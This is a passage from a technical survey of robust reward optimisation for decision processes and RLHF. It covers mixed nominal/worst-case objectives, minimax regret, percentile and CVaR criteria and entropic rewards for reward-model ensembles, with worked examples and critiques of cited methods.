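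Each step contains a maximum over actions and a minimum over rewards. Linear-programming duality replaces the minimum with a maximum of equal value, which leaves one linear program per state. Changing λ changes the objective of this program but not its constraints, so the optimum lies at one of the same finitely many corners for every λ. The algorithm uses parametric linear programming. It finds the best corner for λ = 0, calculates how far λ can rise before a neighbouring corner becomes better, moves there, and repeats until λ = 1. The best mixed value is a continuous, piecewise linear function of λ, and its slope at each λ is the gap P − W for the policy that is optimal there. The number of corners can be exponential in the size of the problem, although Xu and Mannor say the method works well in practice.

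For an infinite horizon with discounting, they solve one parametric program over occupancy measures instead. They assume that states vary independently, which would rule out an ensemble of reward models under the policy-level minimum. But the linear program for a finite ensemble, which Grand-Clément also derives, doesn't need that assumption. Changing its objective from t to λ d·r̂ + (1 − λ)t gives another parametric program. These programs aren't feasible for a language model, which needs a separate training run for each value of λ. Yan and colleagues trained with six values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2.

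### Uncertain transitions

The backward recursion fails when the transition probabilities are uncertain, and Xu and Mannor show why with a small example. The process first moves to state 2 or state 3 with equal probability. State 3 always leads to state 5. State 2 leads to a reward of 10 under the nominal model, but in the worst case it also leads to state 5. In state 5, the choice is between a safe action that earns 5 and a risky action that earns 8 under the nominal model and 4 in the worst case.

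With λ = 0.5, a policy that reaches state 5 through state 3 should take the risky action, since the average of 8 and 4 is 6, which is more than the safe action's 5. The process never reaches state 5 through state 2 under the nominal model, so only the worst case matters on that path, and the safe action is better, with 5 against 4. The best action in state 5 therefore depends on the path taken to it. A policy that uses the path has a mixed value of 6.75, compared with 6.5 for the best policy without memory.

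Memory makes the search for a policy much harder, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time. Grand-Clément notes that maximising the equally weighted average of the returns under two transition models is NP-hard, as is maximising the lower of the two. Scheftelowitsch, Buchholz and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Objective Approaches to Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Parameters*, look for efficient trade-offs between worst, average and best cases among deterministic policies without memory. Their exact algorithm may still have to go through mⁿ policies for n states and m actions, so they also propose a faster heuristic.

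### The cost of robustness in one example

Xu and Mannor tested their method on a machine that wears out. At each stage the operator either replaces the machine at a known cost or keeps running it, in which case it may become more worn. The running cost and the uncertainty about it both rise with wear. With n states of wear, the cost in state h can differ from its estimate by up to 2h/n, which is 2 in the most worn state.

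As λ falls from 1 to 0, the nominal cost rises from 16.79 to 18.76 and the worst-case cost falls from 29.28 to 25.68. Compared with the nominal policy, the fully robust policy has a cost about 12% higher if the estimates are right and about 12% lower in the worst case. Because the trade-off curve is convex, the first reductions in λ from 1 lower the worst-case cost the most per unit of added nominal cost.

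They also simulated each policy 300 times with running costs drawn uniformly from the permitted intervals. Policies with λ near 1 had the lowest average cost, which was almost inevitable because the estimates were the true averages in this simulation. But these policies did worse on measures that gave extra weight to large costs, so an operator who dislikes large losses can benefit from a lower λ even when the estimates are right on average. Because the simulated costs came from the same intervals that defined the uncertainty set, the experiment can't test Xu and Mannor's own objection that worst-case planning depends on getting the set right.

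### A smaller uncertainty set

The mixed objective looks like a compromise between worst-case planning and something else. It is in fact worst-case planning over a smaller set. The nominal return doesn't depend on which r the opponent chooses, so we can move it inside the minimum, and the linearity of the return then combines the two terms:

λ J_r̂(π) + (1 − λ) min over r in R of J_r(π) = min over r in R of J_(λr̂ + (1 − λ)r)(π)

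The right-hand side is the worst-case return over the set

R_λ = { λr̂ + (1 − λ)r : r in R }

which is a copy of R shrunk towards r̂ by a factor of 1 − λ. The same identity holds with a KL penalty.

If R is a ball of radius δ around r̂, then R_λ is a ball of radius (1 − λ)δ. For example, λ = 0.4 with a radius of 0.5 gives the same policy as the pure worst case with a radius of 0.3. For an ellipsoid centred on the fitted parameters, 1 − λ multiplies the constant c that sets the confidence level. In the machine example, the operator plans with a running cost of the estimate plus (1 − λ)2h/n. In all of these cases, the designer could get the same effect as λ by shrinking the set. λ is more useful with a finite ensemble, which has no radius to adjust.

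This makes the mixed objective a weaker answer to the second objection. The designer still has to choose the shape of the set, and now chooses its size through λ. λ also means little without the set it is used with. A λ of 0.6 with an ensemble whose members disagree strongly can produce a more cautious policy than a λ of 0.2 with one whose members nearly agree.

We can also read λ as the probability the designer assigns to r̂ being exactly right. Otherwise, the designer knows only that the true reward is somewhere in R. Averaging over these two cases, and planning for the worst reward in R in the second, gives the mixed objective. This reading is coherent but hard to take literally for a learned reward, because the probability that a neural network is exactly right is close to zero.

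### How much protection remains

Shrinking the set also changes the guarantee. If r* is in R, the policy's true return is at least W(π), but the mixed value is usually higher than W(π) and isn't a lower bound on anything unless r* also lies in the hull of R_λ. The policy no longer has the highest possible W(π) either. We can bound what it gives up. Let π_λ be optimal for the mixed objective, with λ below 1, and let π₀ be optimal for the worst case. Since π_λ has the higher mixed value,

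λP(π_λ) + (1 − λ)W(π_λ) ≥ λP(π₀) + (1 − λ)W(π₀)

and rearranging gives

W(π₀) − W(π_λ) ≤ λ/(1 − λ) × ( P(π_λ) − P(π₀) )

The worst-case return given up is at most λ/(1 − λ) times the nominal return gained. This factor is 2/3 at λ = 0.4, 1.5 at λ = 0.6 and 9 at λ = 0.9. In the machine example, moving from the robust policy to the nominal one lowers the nominal cost by 1.97 and raises the worst-case cost by 3.60, a ratio of about 1.83. A decision maker choosing only between those two policies would therefore switch to the nominal one at λ ≈ 0.65.

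This bound limits the worst-case loss relative to the nominal gain, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum worst-case return. A large enough nominal gain can outweigh a correspondingly large worst-case loss. This is a serious limitation when the nominal gain may itself be an error. Suppose r̂ gives a worthless response a score of 5, and the lowest member of the ensemble correctly gives it 0. A policy that always gives this response still scores 3 on the mixed objective at λ = 0.6, which may be more than any good response can earn. The objective discounts errors in r̂ only by a constant factor, which harder optimisation can offset by finding larger errors.

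The three-response example shows that λ can also be a clumsy control. Under r₁ the responses a, b and c have rewards of 1, 0 and 0.4, and under r₂ they have rewards of 0, 1 and 0.4. Let r̂ = r₁ and leave out the KL penalty. Response c turns out not to be worth using at any λ, so suppose the policy gives a with probability p and b otherwise. For p of at least one half, r₂ is the worst case, and the mixed value is

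λp + (1 − λ)(1 − p) = (1 − λ) + (2λ − 1)p

If λ is below 0.5, the weighted sum falls as p increases, so the best policy is the even split. If λ is above 0.5, it rises, so the best policy always gives a. The worst-case return drops from 0.5 to 0 as λ crosses 0.5. At λ = 0.5, every p from one half to 1 is optimal. No value of λ makes a 75/25 split the only optimal policy, although that split is Pareto efficient. A designer who wants it could instead maximise the nominal return subject to a worst-case return of at least 0.25.

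The smaller set explains the jump. Every member of R_λ gives r₁ a weight of at least λ, and the opponent's best choice in the original game was the even mixture of r₁ and r₂. When λ is at most 0.5, the opponent can still choose that mixture, so adding the nominal term changes nothing. More generally, for any ensemble that includes the nominal reward r̂, if the opponent's worst-case mixture gives r̂ a weight of w, the worst-case optimal policy stays optimal for every λ up to w.

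A KL penalty smooths the jump but does not remove the flat region. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives each response equal probability, the optimal probabilities are as follows.

| λ | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 42% | 42% | 16% |
| 0.55 | 63% | 23% | 14% |
| 0.6 | 79% | 11% | 11% |
| 0.7 | 94% | 2% | 5% |

Varying λ has no effect over half of its range here, and most of the change in the policy happens between 0.5 and 0.7. An experimenter who tries λ in steps of 0.2 could easily miss where the policy changes.

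### The language-model version

In their version for RLHF, Yan and colleagues repeat the four objections of Xu and Mannor almost point by point. They include the KL penalty in both returns, and their worst-case term is

J_robust(π) = min over r in R of Σ_x E_(y∼π)[ r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) ]

The minimum is outside the sum over prompts, so it is the policy-level minimum. The exact solution has the usual form, with a blended reward: π(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp( [λr̂ + (1 − λ) Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ]/β ), where the wᵢ are the opponent's weights on the ensemble members.

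Both r̂ and R come from one reward model with five heads, each with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ for a response. Training has two stages. The first fits an ordinary reward model with a single output to the human comparisons. In the second, each comparison goes to one randomly chosen head, so each head learns from about a fifth of the data. The head's reward for a response is a random draw, r = μ + ξσ, where ξ comes from a standard normal distribution. Its loss on a comparison is

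( r⁺ − α(p̂ − ½) )² + ( r⁻ + α(p̂ − ½) )²

where r⁺ and r⁻ are its rewards for the preferred and rejected responses, p̂ is the first-stage model's probability that people prefer the first to the second, and α sets the scale. If p̂ = 0.9, the two targets are 0.4α and −0.4α.

These targets have the advantage of being symmetric around zero, which gives all five heads the same scale and roughly the same zero point. Taking a minimum across heads requires both. But the loss no longer uses the human label. If we swap the two responses, p̂ becomes 1 − p̂ and the loss stays the same. When the first-stage model ranks a pair wrongly, the second stage trains the heads to reproduce that ranking. The five heads are therefore learning to imitate one reward model from different samples of the data. Their disagreement may show where that imitation is difficult, but it's a doubtful guide to where the first-stage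 model is wrong about people's preferences.

### Does the standard deviation measure confidence?

For each response, Yan and colleagues take the nominal reward from the head with the lowest standard deviation, on the grounds that this head is the most confident. Their argument rests on the gradient of the loss. Averaging over the random draw, the loss for a response with target T is

E[ (μ + ξσ − T)² ] = (μ − T)² + σ²

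The gradient with respect to σ is 2σ. They observe that this is never negative, so training reduces σ, and they interpret the reduction as growing confidence. But the gradient doesn't depend on the error, μ − T, so training pushes σ towards zero on every example, including those where the head's mean is far from its target. The loss is lowest when σ is zero everywhere.

Unlike the squared-error loss, a Gaussian likelihood would train a head with large errors to output a large σ. The loss would be log σ + (μ − T)²/(2σ²), which is lowest at σ = |μ − T|.

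The standard deviation σ could still provide some useful information by accident. Training shrinks σ on the training examples but may shrink it less on unfamiliar responses, so a large σ might indicate that a response is unlike the training data. This is a guess about how the network generalises, and the network could instead shrink σ everywhere. σ also helps little in deciding which of the five heads to trust, since all five learned from random samples of the same data.

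Yan and colleagues offer some empirical support. The nominal reward is higher for the preferred response in 75.6% of test comparisons, against 74.5% for a conventional reward model, with gains ranging from 0.4 points on comprehension to 1.8 points on mathematics. However, the two models also differ in their loss and number of heads. A comparison with a randomly chosen head, or with the average of the five, would show whether the selection rule itself helps.

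Because the selection rule can choose a different head for each response, r̂ may not match any single head or any fixed average of them. The nominal return can then be lower than the policy-level worst case if the most "confident" head often gives the lowest reward.

### Which minimum do the experiments use?

The equations use a policy-level minimum, but the experiments appear to use a response-level one. Yan and colleagues describe the minimum, the mean and the mixed version as ways of "integrating" the heads' scores into a reward. They plot the mixed reward for individual preferred and rejected responses, and compare the minimum across heads with the annotated scores in a dataset. They also attribute the method's stability to the minimum narrowing the range of rewards. That can be true of a minimum taken separately for each response. Under the policy-level minimum, training would use the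 scores of whichever head had the lowest average (or a fixed mixture of heads if several tied), and those scores need not have a narrower range than the others.

If this reading is right, the reward in training is

λ r̂(x,y) + (1 − λ) minᵢ rᵢ(x,y) = r̂(x,y) − (1 − λ)( r̂(x,y) − minᵢ rᵢ(x,y) )

so each response pays a penalty proportional to the gap between its nominal score and its lowest score. This is a sensible way to discourage responses on which the heads disagree. But when λ is below 1, it gives a lower value than the published objective to any policy that mixes responses on which different heads score lowest.

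In the three-response example with r̂ = r₁ and no KL penalty, the response-level scores are λ for a, 0 for b and 0.4 for c. The best policy under these scores always gives c when λ is below 0.4 and always gives a when it is above. Under the published objective, the best policy splits evenly between a and b when λ is below 0.5 and always gives a when it is above. At λ = 0.45, the best policy under the published objective is therefore the even split, with a worst-case return of 0.5, while the best policy under the response-level version always gives a and has a worst-case return of 0. The response-level version gives less protection here because its extra pessimism lowers the score of the even split from 0.5 to 0.225.

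The choice of reward models matters for either minimum. Yan and colleagues suggest replacing the five heads with separate reward models built on different language models, whose errors would probably be more varied. On one preference dataset, the average scores of five such models ranged from −0.98 for one based on Qwen2-72B to 6.70 for one based on Baichuan2-177B. A minimum over the raw scores would mostly select the models with low averages, whatever the quality of the response. Yan and colleagues propose subtracting each model's mean on that dataset and dividing by its standard deviation, but they did not train a policy this way. This would align the models' scores on average, but the response-level minimum also requires a common zero point for each prompt.

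## Less pessimistic objectives: regret, risk measures and variance penalties

A policy's worst-case return depends on the arbitrary zero point of each reward function. Regret, the gap between a policy's return and the best return possible under the same reward function, avoids this problem. It also prevents a reward function from determining the choice just because every response scores badly under it, even when the responses hardly differ there. Suppose response a earns 10 under one reward function and 0 under another, while response b earns 1 and 0.1. The policy with the best worst-case return always gives b, which gives up 9 under the first reward function to gain 0.1 under the second.

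### Minimax regret

Regan and Boutilier define the criterion for uncertain rewards in three stages:

Reg(π, r) = max over π′ of J_r(π′) − J_r(π)

MaxReg(π) = max over r in R of Reg(π, r)

MinimaxReg = min over π of MaxReg(π)

A policy's regret under a given reward function is what it loses compared with the best policy for that function. Its maximum regret is the largest such loss over the set of reward functions, and the minimax-regret policy minimises this maximum. The statistician Leonard Savage suggested the idea but, as Regan and Boutilier note, did not endorse it.

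In the example, a policy that gives a with probability p has a regret of 9(1 − p) under one reward function and 0.1p under the other. The two are equal, at about 0.1, when p ≈ 0.99. If r* is in R, no other policy can beat the policy with this p by more than about 0.1. The same bound holds if r* is only in the hull of R, because the regret of a fixed policy is convex in the reward and is therefore largest at a member of R.

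Adding a constant to a reward function raises the policy's return and the best possible return equally, so the regret stays the same. In the earlier three-response example, where r₁ gives a, b and c rewards of 1, 0 and 0.4, and r₂ gives them 0, 1 and 0.4, the minimax-regret policy is an even split of a and b. Adding 1 to every reward under r₁ doesn't change this policy, although it changes the worst-case choice. In one-step problems such as RLHF, the constant can differ between prompts. The scale of each reward function still matters. Doubling r₁ raises the policy's probability of choosing a from one half to two thirds.

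For a finite ensemble with known transitions, minimax regret is about as easy to compute as the worst-case return. The designer solves an ordinary MDP for each member i to find its best return Vᵢ, then maximises the minimum over i of J_i(π) − Vᵢ. This is the earlier linear program with Vᵢ subtracted from each member's return.

### Computing regret for a polytope of rewards

The largest regret is much harder to compute over a polytope of rewards. For a fixed policy with occupancy measure d, finding the lowest return over the polytope is a linear program. Finding the largest regret means choosing a reward function r and a rival policy g together to maximise r·(g − d), which multiplies two unknowns. The maximum lies at a corner of the polytope, but a box of intervals for 50 state-action pairs has 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) corners. Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain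 MDPs*, credit Xu and Mannor with proving in 2009 that the problem is NP-hard.

Regan and Boutilier's method builds up a short list of opponents, each a reward function paired with a rival policy. A linear program finds the best policy against the list. A mixed-integer program, in which some variables must be whole numbers, then finds the opponent that causes this policy the most regret, and this opponent is added to the list. The method repeats these two steps until the new opponent causes no more regret than those already listed. The mixed-integer program has a yes-or-no variable for every state-action pair and takes up nearly all the computing time. Dropping the whole-number requirement makes it far faster, and in their randomly generated MDPs the resulting error in minimax regret averaged well under 10%.

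Another approach narrows down the rival policies in advance. A policy is non-dominated if it is the best policy for some reward function in R, and only non-dominated policies can be the rival that causes the most regret. Once the designer has listed them, finding the worst reward function for each is a linear program. In the three-response example, always giving a and always giving b are non-dominated, but always giving c is not, because no mixture of r₁ and r₂ makes c the best response.

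Each non-dominated policy is optimal in one region of reward space, and together these regions make up R. Oh and Kim's algorithm starts in one region, works out its boundaries, and crosses each boundary to find the neighbouring policy. Its running time grows linearly with the number of non-dominated policies, while that of Regan and Boutilier's earlier method grows faster than linearly. Oh and Kim's algorithm also ran orders of magnitude faster. But the number of non-dominated policies can be enormous.

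Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, write a policy's regret as the expected sum of a gap at each step. The gap is how much worse the chosen action is than the best one, assuming optimal behaviour afterwards. They let an adversary pick new costs and transitions at every step and solve this game by dynamic programming. They claim the result is exact when the uncertainties at different state-action pairs are independent, but a simple case contradicts this. Suppose two actions each cost 0 or 1, independently, and a policy picks between them with equal probability. Its regret is at most 0.5 whatever the costs are. In the game, the adversary sees the chosen action first, so it can make that action cost 1 and the other cost 0, for a regret of 1. The game's value is therefore better understood as an upper bound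 on the regret.

Computing the minimax-regret solution is worth the effort when the designer can ask people about the reward. Regan and Boutilier used the solution to choose bound queries, focusing on uncertain rewards for state-action pairs often visited by the chosen policy or by the alternative against which its regret is greatest. In MDPs with 50 unknown rewards, they reached a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 yes-or-no questions on average, with about 68% of the original uncertainty (measured by total interval length) remaining. This suggests that much of the uncertainty about a reward doesn't affect which policy is best. However, the simulated users always answered correctly, which real users won't.

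Having more than one policy can help if the designer will learn which reward function is right before the system runs. In *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) prepare k deterministic policies so that, for each candidate MDP, at least one has low regret. In the three-response example, the best single deterministic policy always gives c, with a maximum regret of 0.6. Preparing two policies, one that gives a and one that gives b, reduces this to 0. Across their benchmarks, adding the second policy reduced regret the most, often to near zero.

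They also prove that the problem is NP-hard even for k = 1. This is compatible with the easy linear program for ensembles, because their problem excludes randomised policies and lets transitions differ between candidates. For a language model, the method would be suitable when the candidates correspond to known types of user and the system can tell which type it is serving. It doesn't help when nobody finds out which reward model is right.

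### A percentile of the return

Worst-case return and minimax regret give an implausible reward function in R the same influence as a plausible one. If the designer has a probability distribution over reward functions, a percentile can take plausibility into account. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, study criteria of this kind. The basic one is

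max over π and y of y, subject to P( J_r(π) ≥ y ) ≥ 1 − ε

With ε = 0.05, this finds the policy with the highest return that the designer can be 95% confident of getting. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) notes that ε = 0 gives the worst-case return and ε = 0.5 the median. The percentile does provide a bound, y, although Regan and Boutilier object that it does not bound performance. The bound holds only with probability 1 − ε, and only if the distribution is right.

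When the rewards are jointly Gaussian with mean r̂ and covariance matrix Σ, the return of a policy with occupancy measure d is also Gaussian, and the percentile has an exact formula:

y = d·r̂ − z √(dᵀΣd)

Here z is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the confidence level, such as 1.64 for 95%. The percentile equals the worst-case return over an ellipsoid of radius z. An ellipsoid that contains the true reward function with 95% probability is much larger, with a radius of about 8.2 for 50 independent unknown rewards. The margin is smaller for the percentile because it bounds only the chosen policy's return, whereas the larger ellipsoid gives a bound that holds for all policies at once.

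For ε up to 0.5, this is a second-order cone program, which standard solvers handle efficiently. *Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2022) extends the formula to other elliptically symmetric distributions, whose densities have ellipsoidal contours like a Gaussian's. For general reward distributions the problem is NP-hard, according to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which attributes both this result and the Gaussian one to Delage and Mannor. An ensemble of 100 equally likely reward functions gives some sense of why: with ε = 0.2, the designer may ignore any 20, and there are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose them.

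The main weakness of the percentile is that it ignores how low the worst returns are. Suppose a policy's return is 1 under eight of ten equally likely reward models and −1 under the other two. At ε = 0.2 its percentile return is 1, and it would still be 1 if the two low returns were −100. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) instead averages the worst fraction ε of returns, which gives −1 in the original case and −100 in the altered one. With an ensemble, CVaR is the worst-case return over a restricted hull of the reward models, which in this example contains only mixtures that give no model a weight above one half. Optimising a policy for CVaR is then a linear program.

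Ruan, Chen and Ho (2023), in *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity*, nevertheless prefer the percentile because it is easier to estimate from limited data. In their test, two actions had rewards with the same heavy-tailed distribution, except that one was shifted upwards. With 1,000 samples of each, a decision maker who compared percentiles picked the better action more often than one who compared CVaR, and the advantage grew as the tails got heavier. But the percentile is more stable because it ignores extreme losses, which may be what the designer is worried about.

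Ruan and colleagues optimise a weighted average of the mean and the percentile, much like the mixed objective. They also allow for errors in the reward distribution by taking the worst case over distributions close to a reference one. They prove that, for an elliptical reference distribution and a suitable measure of distance, the worst-case percentile equals the ordinary percentile at a stricter confidence level. A designer who doubts the distribution can therefore choose a smaller ε, but needs to know how wrong the distribution might be to apply the theorem.

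### Mean, variance and the entropic reward

Computing a percentile of the return requires estimating the policy's return under every reward function. Ensemble methods for language models usually score one response at a time instead. Coste and colleagues compared three rules for combining the ensemble members' scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives all three from a single formula.

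Let p be the distribution of the reward for one response, for example the ensemble members' scores with equal weights. An adversary can replace p with any other distribution Q but must pay β KL(Q‖p) to do so. The response's score is the lowest total of expected reward and payment that the adversary can reach:

r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β KL(Q‖p) } = −β log E_p[ exp(−r/β) ]

To prove the second equality, let Q* be proportional to p exp(−r/β). The expression in braces then equals −β log E_p[ exp(−r/β) ] + β KL(Q‖Q*), which is lowest when Q = Q*. The algebra is the same as for the KL-regularised policy, with the sign of the reward reversed. The result, r̃, is the entropic reward.

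When β is large, changing p is too expensive for the adversary, and r̃ tends to the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary can move nearly all the probability to the lowest score, and r̃ tends to the minimum. If p is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², then E_p[ exp(−r/β) ] = exp( −μ/β + σ²/(2β²) ), and so

r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β)

This is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β). For other distributions it is only an approximation, sometimes a poor one. If eight of ten ensemble members give a response a score of 1 and the other two give it −1, the mean is 0.6 and the variance is 0.64.

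| β | Entropic reward | μ − σ²/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.6 |

At β = 1, for example, the entropic reward is −log( 0.8e⁻¹ + 0.2e ) = 0.18. The variance formula gives a higher figure because it ignores the lopsided shape of the distribution, in which the outlying scores are all low. At β = 0.1 it errs in the other direction and gives −2.6, although no member scored the response below −1. This happens for any β below 0.2. (Hahami and colleagues estimate the variance by dividing by nine instead of ten, which lowers the two figures to 0.24 and about −3.0.)

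Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance formula as the default for small ensembles, arguing that a few members are too few to estimate the finer shape of the distribution. With five members, even the estimated variance has a relative error of about 71%. But the exact formula doesn't require separate estimates of skewness or other measures of shape, and it always gives a score within the range of the members' scores. Which formula is better depends on what the ensemble represents. If the members are the only candidates, a score below all of them makes no sense. If they are a small sample from a wider range of plausible reward models, the true reward could well be lower than any of their scores, and the exact formula will tend to be too optimistic.

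Theory fixes the size of the variance penalty only if the adversary's β equals the coefficient of the KL penalty on the policy. Hahami and colleagues assume this for simplicity and acknowledge that the two coefficients have different roles. Lowering the shared β from 1 to 0.1 lets the policy move further from π_ref and also multiplies the variance penalty by ten. Under the same assumption, the optimal policy weights each response by π_ref times the harmonic mean of exp(rᵢ/β) across members, whereas the mean rule uses the geometric mean. One member with a very low score is enough to make the harmonic mean small.

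Uncertainty can also raise the score. Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic version, β log E_p[ exp(r/β) ], from a Bayesian argument that treats rewards as evidence of optimal behaviour. In the ten-member example at β = 1, it gives 0.81, which is above the mean. A designer who only wants the highest expected return should use the mean, because the return is linear in the reward. A penalty therefore needs a justification from outside the formula, such as evidence that training steers the policy towards responses that the reward models overrate.

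The mean also has an advantage when members have different zero points. Adding a constant to one member's scores for all responses to a prompt shifts their means equally, so the optimal policy does not change. However, it can change the variance by different amounts for different responses, and so change their ranking under a variance penalty.

Scoring responses separately can lead to a worse policy here too. In the three-response example, with β = 1 and r₁ and r₂ as the ensemble, the entropic reward is 0.38 for a and b and 0.4 for c. Without a KL penalty, the best policy under this reward always gives c, as it does under the response-level minimum, instead of splitting evenly between a and b.

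### Regret for language models

The exact algorithms for minimax regret are far too slow for a language model. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, find a version of the problem with a simple solution. They use distributions over reward functions, since users may value the same response differently. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. For each prompt, they allow every distribution within Wasserstein distance δ of the one that puts all its probability on r̂.

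This reduces to a ball of reward functions because the return is linear in the reward, so only the average reward function of each distribution matters. Shifting the average by more than δ would require moving probability by more than δ on average, and the designer can reach any average within δ by putting all the probability there. The set of possible averages is therefore exactly the ball ‖r − r̂‖ ≤ δ. Since only the average matters, disagreement between users has no effect, and a response that half of them love and half hate counts the same as one that leaves everybody indifferent.

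The errors at different prompts are independent, so if the policy can choose its response probabilities freely at each prompt, each prompt is a separate problem. Write eᵢ for the policy that always gives response i. The best policy for any reward function always gives a single response, so the maximum regret of π is

max over i and ‖u‖ ≤ δ of (eᵢ − π)·(r̂ + u) = max over i of { r̂ᵢ − π·r̂ + δ‖eᵢ − π‖* }

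where ‖·‖* is the dual norm. If δ limits the sum of absolute errors (an ℓ1 budget), the dual norm is the largest absolute entry of eᵢ − π, which is 1 − πᵢ. The maximum regret is then

δ + max over i of ( r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ ) − π·r̂

Under the regret objective, the adversary adds its whole ℓ1 budget δ to one response that has a high nominal reward but a low probability. Under the worst-case return, it instead subtracts the budget from the policy's most probable response, which gives π·r̂ − δ max πᵢ. If δ instead limits the largest single error, the worst-case policy is unaffected, but the regret policy is the same as under an ℓ1 budget of 2δ.

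To minimise the maximum regret, the policy has to give some probability to each response that the adversary might promote, without losing too much nominal reward. The solution sets a threshold t. Every response other than the top-ranked one receives probability (r̂ᵢ − t)/δ if its nominal reward is above t and nothing otherwise, and the top-ranked response receives the rest. Wang and colleagues call this water-filling. In general, t is the lowest value for which

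- the rewards above t exceed it by no more than δ in total,
- the rewards above t fall short of the highest reward by no more than δ in total.

If the shortfall were larger than δ, lowering t further would cost more nominal reward than it would save in regret.

Take r̂ = (1, 0.8, 0) and δ = 1. At t = 0.4, the first two rewards exceed the threshold by 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to 1, and their total shortfall is only 0.2. The policy is therefore (0.6, 0.4, 0), and its maximum regret is 0.48, compared with 0.8 for always giving the top response.

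The worst-case return for the same set is highest at (0.5, 0.5, 0). Moving probability p − 0.5 from the second response to the first would gain 0.2 in nominal reward per unit moved but add 1 per unit to the penalty. The worst-case policy therefore ignores the ranking of the top two responses. A comparison across budgets shows the difference more fully:

| δ | Lowest maximum regret | Highest worst-case return |
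|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 0.25 | (0.9, 0.1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| 0.5 | (0.7, 0.3, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| 3 | (0.47, 0.4, 0.13) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) |

As δ grows, the regret policy changes gradually, while the worst-case policy jumps from one even split to another. Both tend to the uniform distribution, which for a language model would mean random strings of text, so this kind of set is useful only when δ is limited.

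Wang and colleagues prove that the regret policy earns at least as much true reward as the worst-case policy whenever r̂ ranks the responses correctly. If the true rewards are (1, 0.8, 0), for instance, the regret policy earns 0.92 and the worst-case policy 0.9. But if the ranking is correct, hedging is unnecessary, because always giving the top response earns 1. The theorem doesn't cover the case that motivates robust training, in which r̂ overrates a response. If the true rewards are (0, 0.8, 0), which are also within the budget, the regret policy earns 0.32 and the worst-case policy 0.4.

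They also compare bounds on true regret when the set allows larger errors on responses that the data rarely cover. The bound for the worst-case policy depends on how well the data cover the best policy, while the bound for the regret policy depends on how well they cover the differences between the best policy and every other policy that is optimal for some reward function in the set. The regret policy's bound is tighter when all these other policies resemble the best one. It can be much looser when one of them often gives a response that the data rarely cover, which can easily happen because the set allows large errors on such responses.

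For training, Wang and colleagues replace the maximum with a smooth approximation. In the gradient, this amounts to adding a bonus to r̂ that is largest for responses with a high nominal reward and a low probability. Since the probability of a complete response is tiny, they divide it by the total probability of the responses sampled for that prompt. But in the published formula, the bonuses shrink roughly in proportion to the smallest of these shares. If the log-probabilities of two responses in the group differ by 20, a modest gap for texts of several hundred tokens, the smallest share is about two in a billion and the bonuses are close to zero. Unless the code rescales the probabilities further, the training method may have little to do with the water-filling solution.

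### Low regret and absolute harm

A bound on regret does not guarantee a minimum return. If every available response to a prompt has a true reward between −100 and −99, any policy has a regret of at most 1 on that prompt, but every policy does serious harm. A designer who could choose not to deploy the system would have to include that option among the policies or check the return separately.

A policy that minimises regret can also risk avoidable harm. Suppose a safe response has a reward of 0, and a risky one has a reward of 10 under one reward function and −9 under another. The worst-case policy always gives the safe response, so its return is 0. The minimax-regret policy gives the risky response 53% of the time, because missing a gain of 10 counts as a loss. If the less favourable reward function is correct, the minimax-regret policy's average return is −4.7.

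With an ensemble, this makes regret vulnerable to a single faulty member. Suppose five reward models all score a good response at 1. Four of them correctly score a worthless response at 0, but the fifth scores it at 20. The policy that always gives the good response has the highest worst-case return, but its regret under the faulty model is 19, so the minimax-regret policy gives the worthless response 95% of the time.

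## Statistical guarantees when the set contains the true reward

If the uncertainty set contains the true reward r*, the policy with the best worst case can't lose much true return to any policy whose own return is well known. The proof takes two lines. Write W(π) for the lowest return of π over R, let π̂ be a policy that maximises W, and let π be any policy we want to compare it with. Then

J_r*(π̂) ≥ W(π̂) ≥ W(π)

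The left inequality holds because r* is one of the reward functions in the minimum, and the right one because π̂ maximises W. Subtracting both ends from J_r*(π) gives

J_r*(π) − J_r*(π̂) ≤ J_r*(π) − W(π)

The left side is the true return that π̂ loses to π. The right side depends only on how uncertain the return of π is, and π̂ doesn't appear in it. (If training only gets within ε of the highest worst-case return, the bound grows by ε.)

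Suppose response A has a reward between 0.6 and 0.8, response B between 0.5 and 0.9, and a thousand unfamiliar responses between 0 and 1. The worst-case policy gives A. Its loss relative to B is bounded by 0.4, though it can't actually exceed 0.3. Relative to an unfamiliar response whose true reward is 1, the bound is 1, which is uninformative. So the guarantee covers every comparison policy at once, but it is only informative for those whose returns the data constrain tightly.

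### Coverage of one good policy

Ordinary training has no such bound. If π_n maximises the nominal return, its true loss to π is at most

[ J_r*(π) − J_r̂(π) ] + [ J_r̂(π_n) − J_r*(π_n) ]

The second bracket is the amount by which r̂ overrates the policy that training selected for its high estimated return. We don't know in advance which policy training will select, so to bound this bracket we need r̂ to be accurate for every policy that training could reach.

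The difference is easy to put into numbers. Let π_data(y|x) be the probability of each response in the data, and define the coverage coefficient of a policy as

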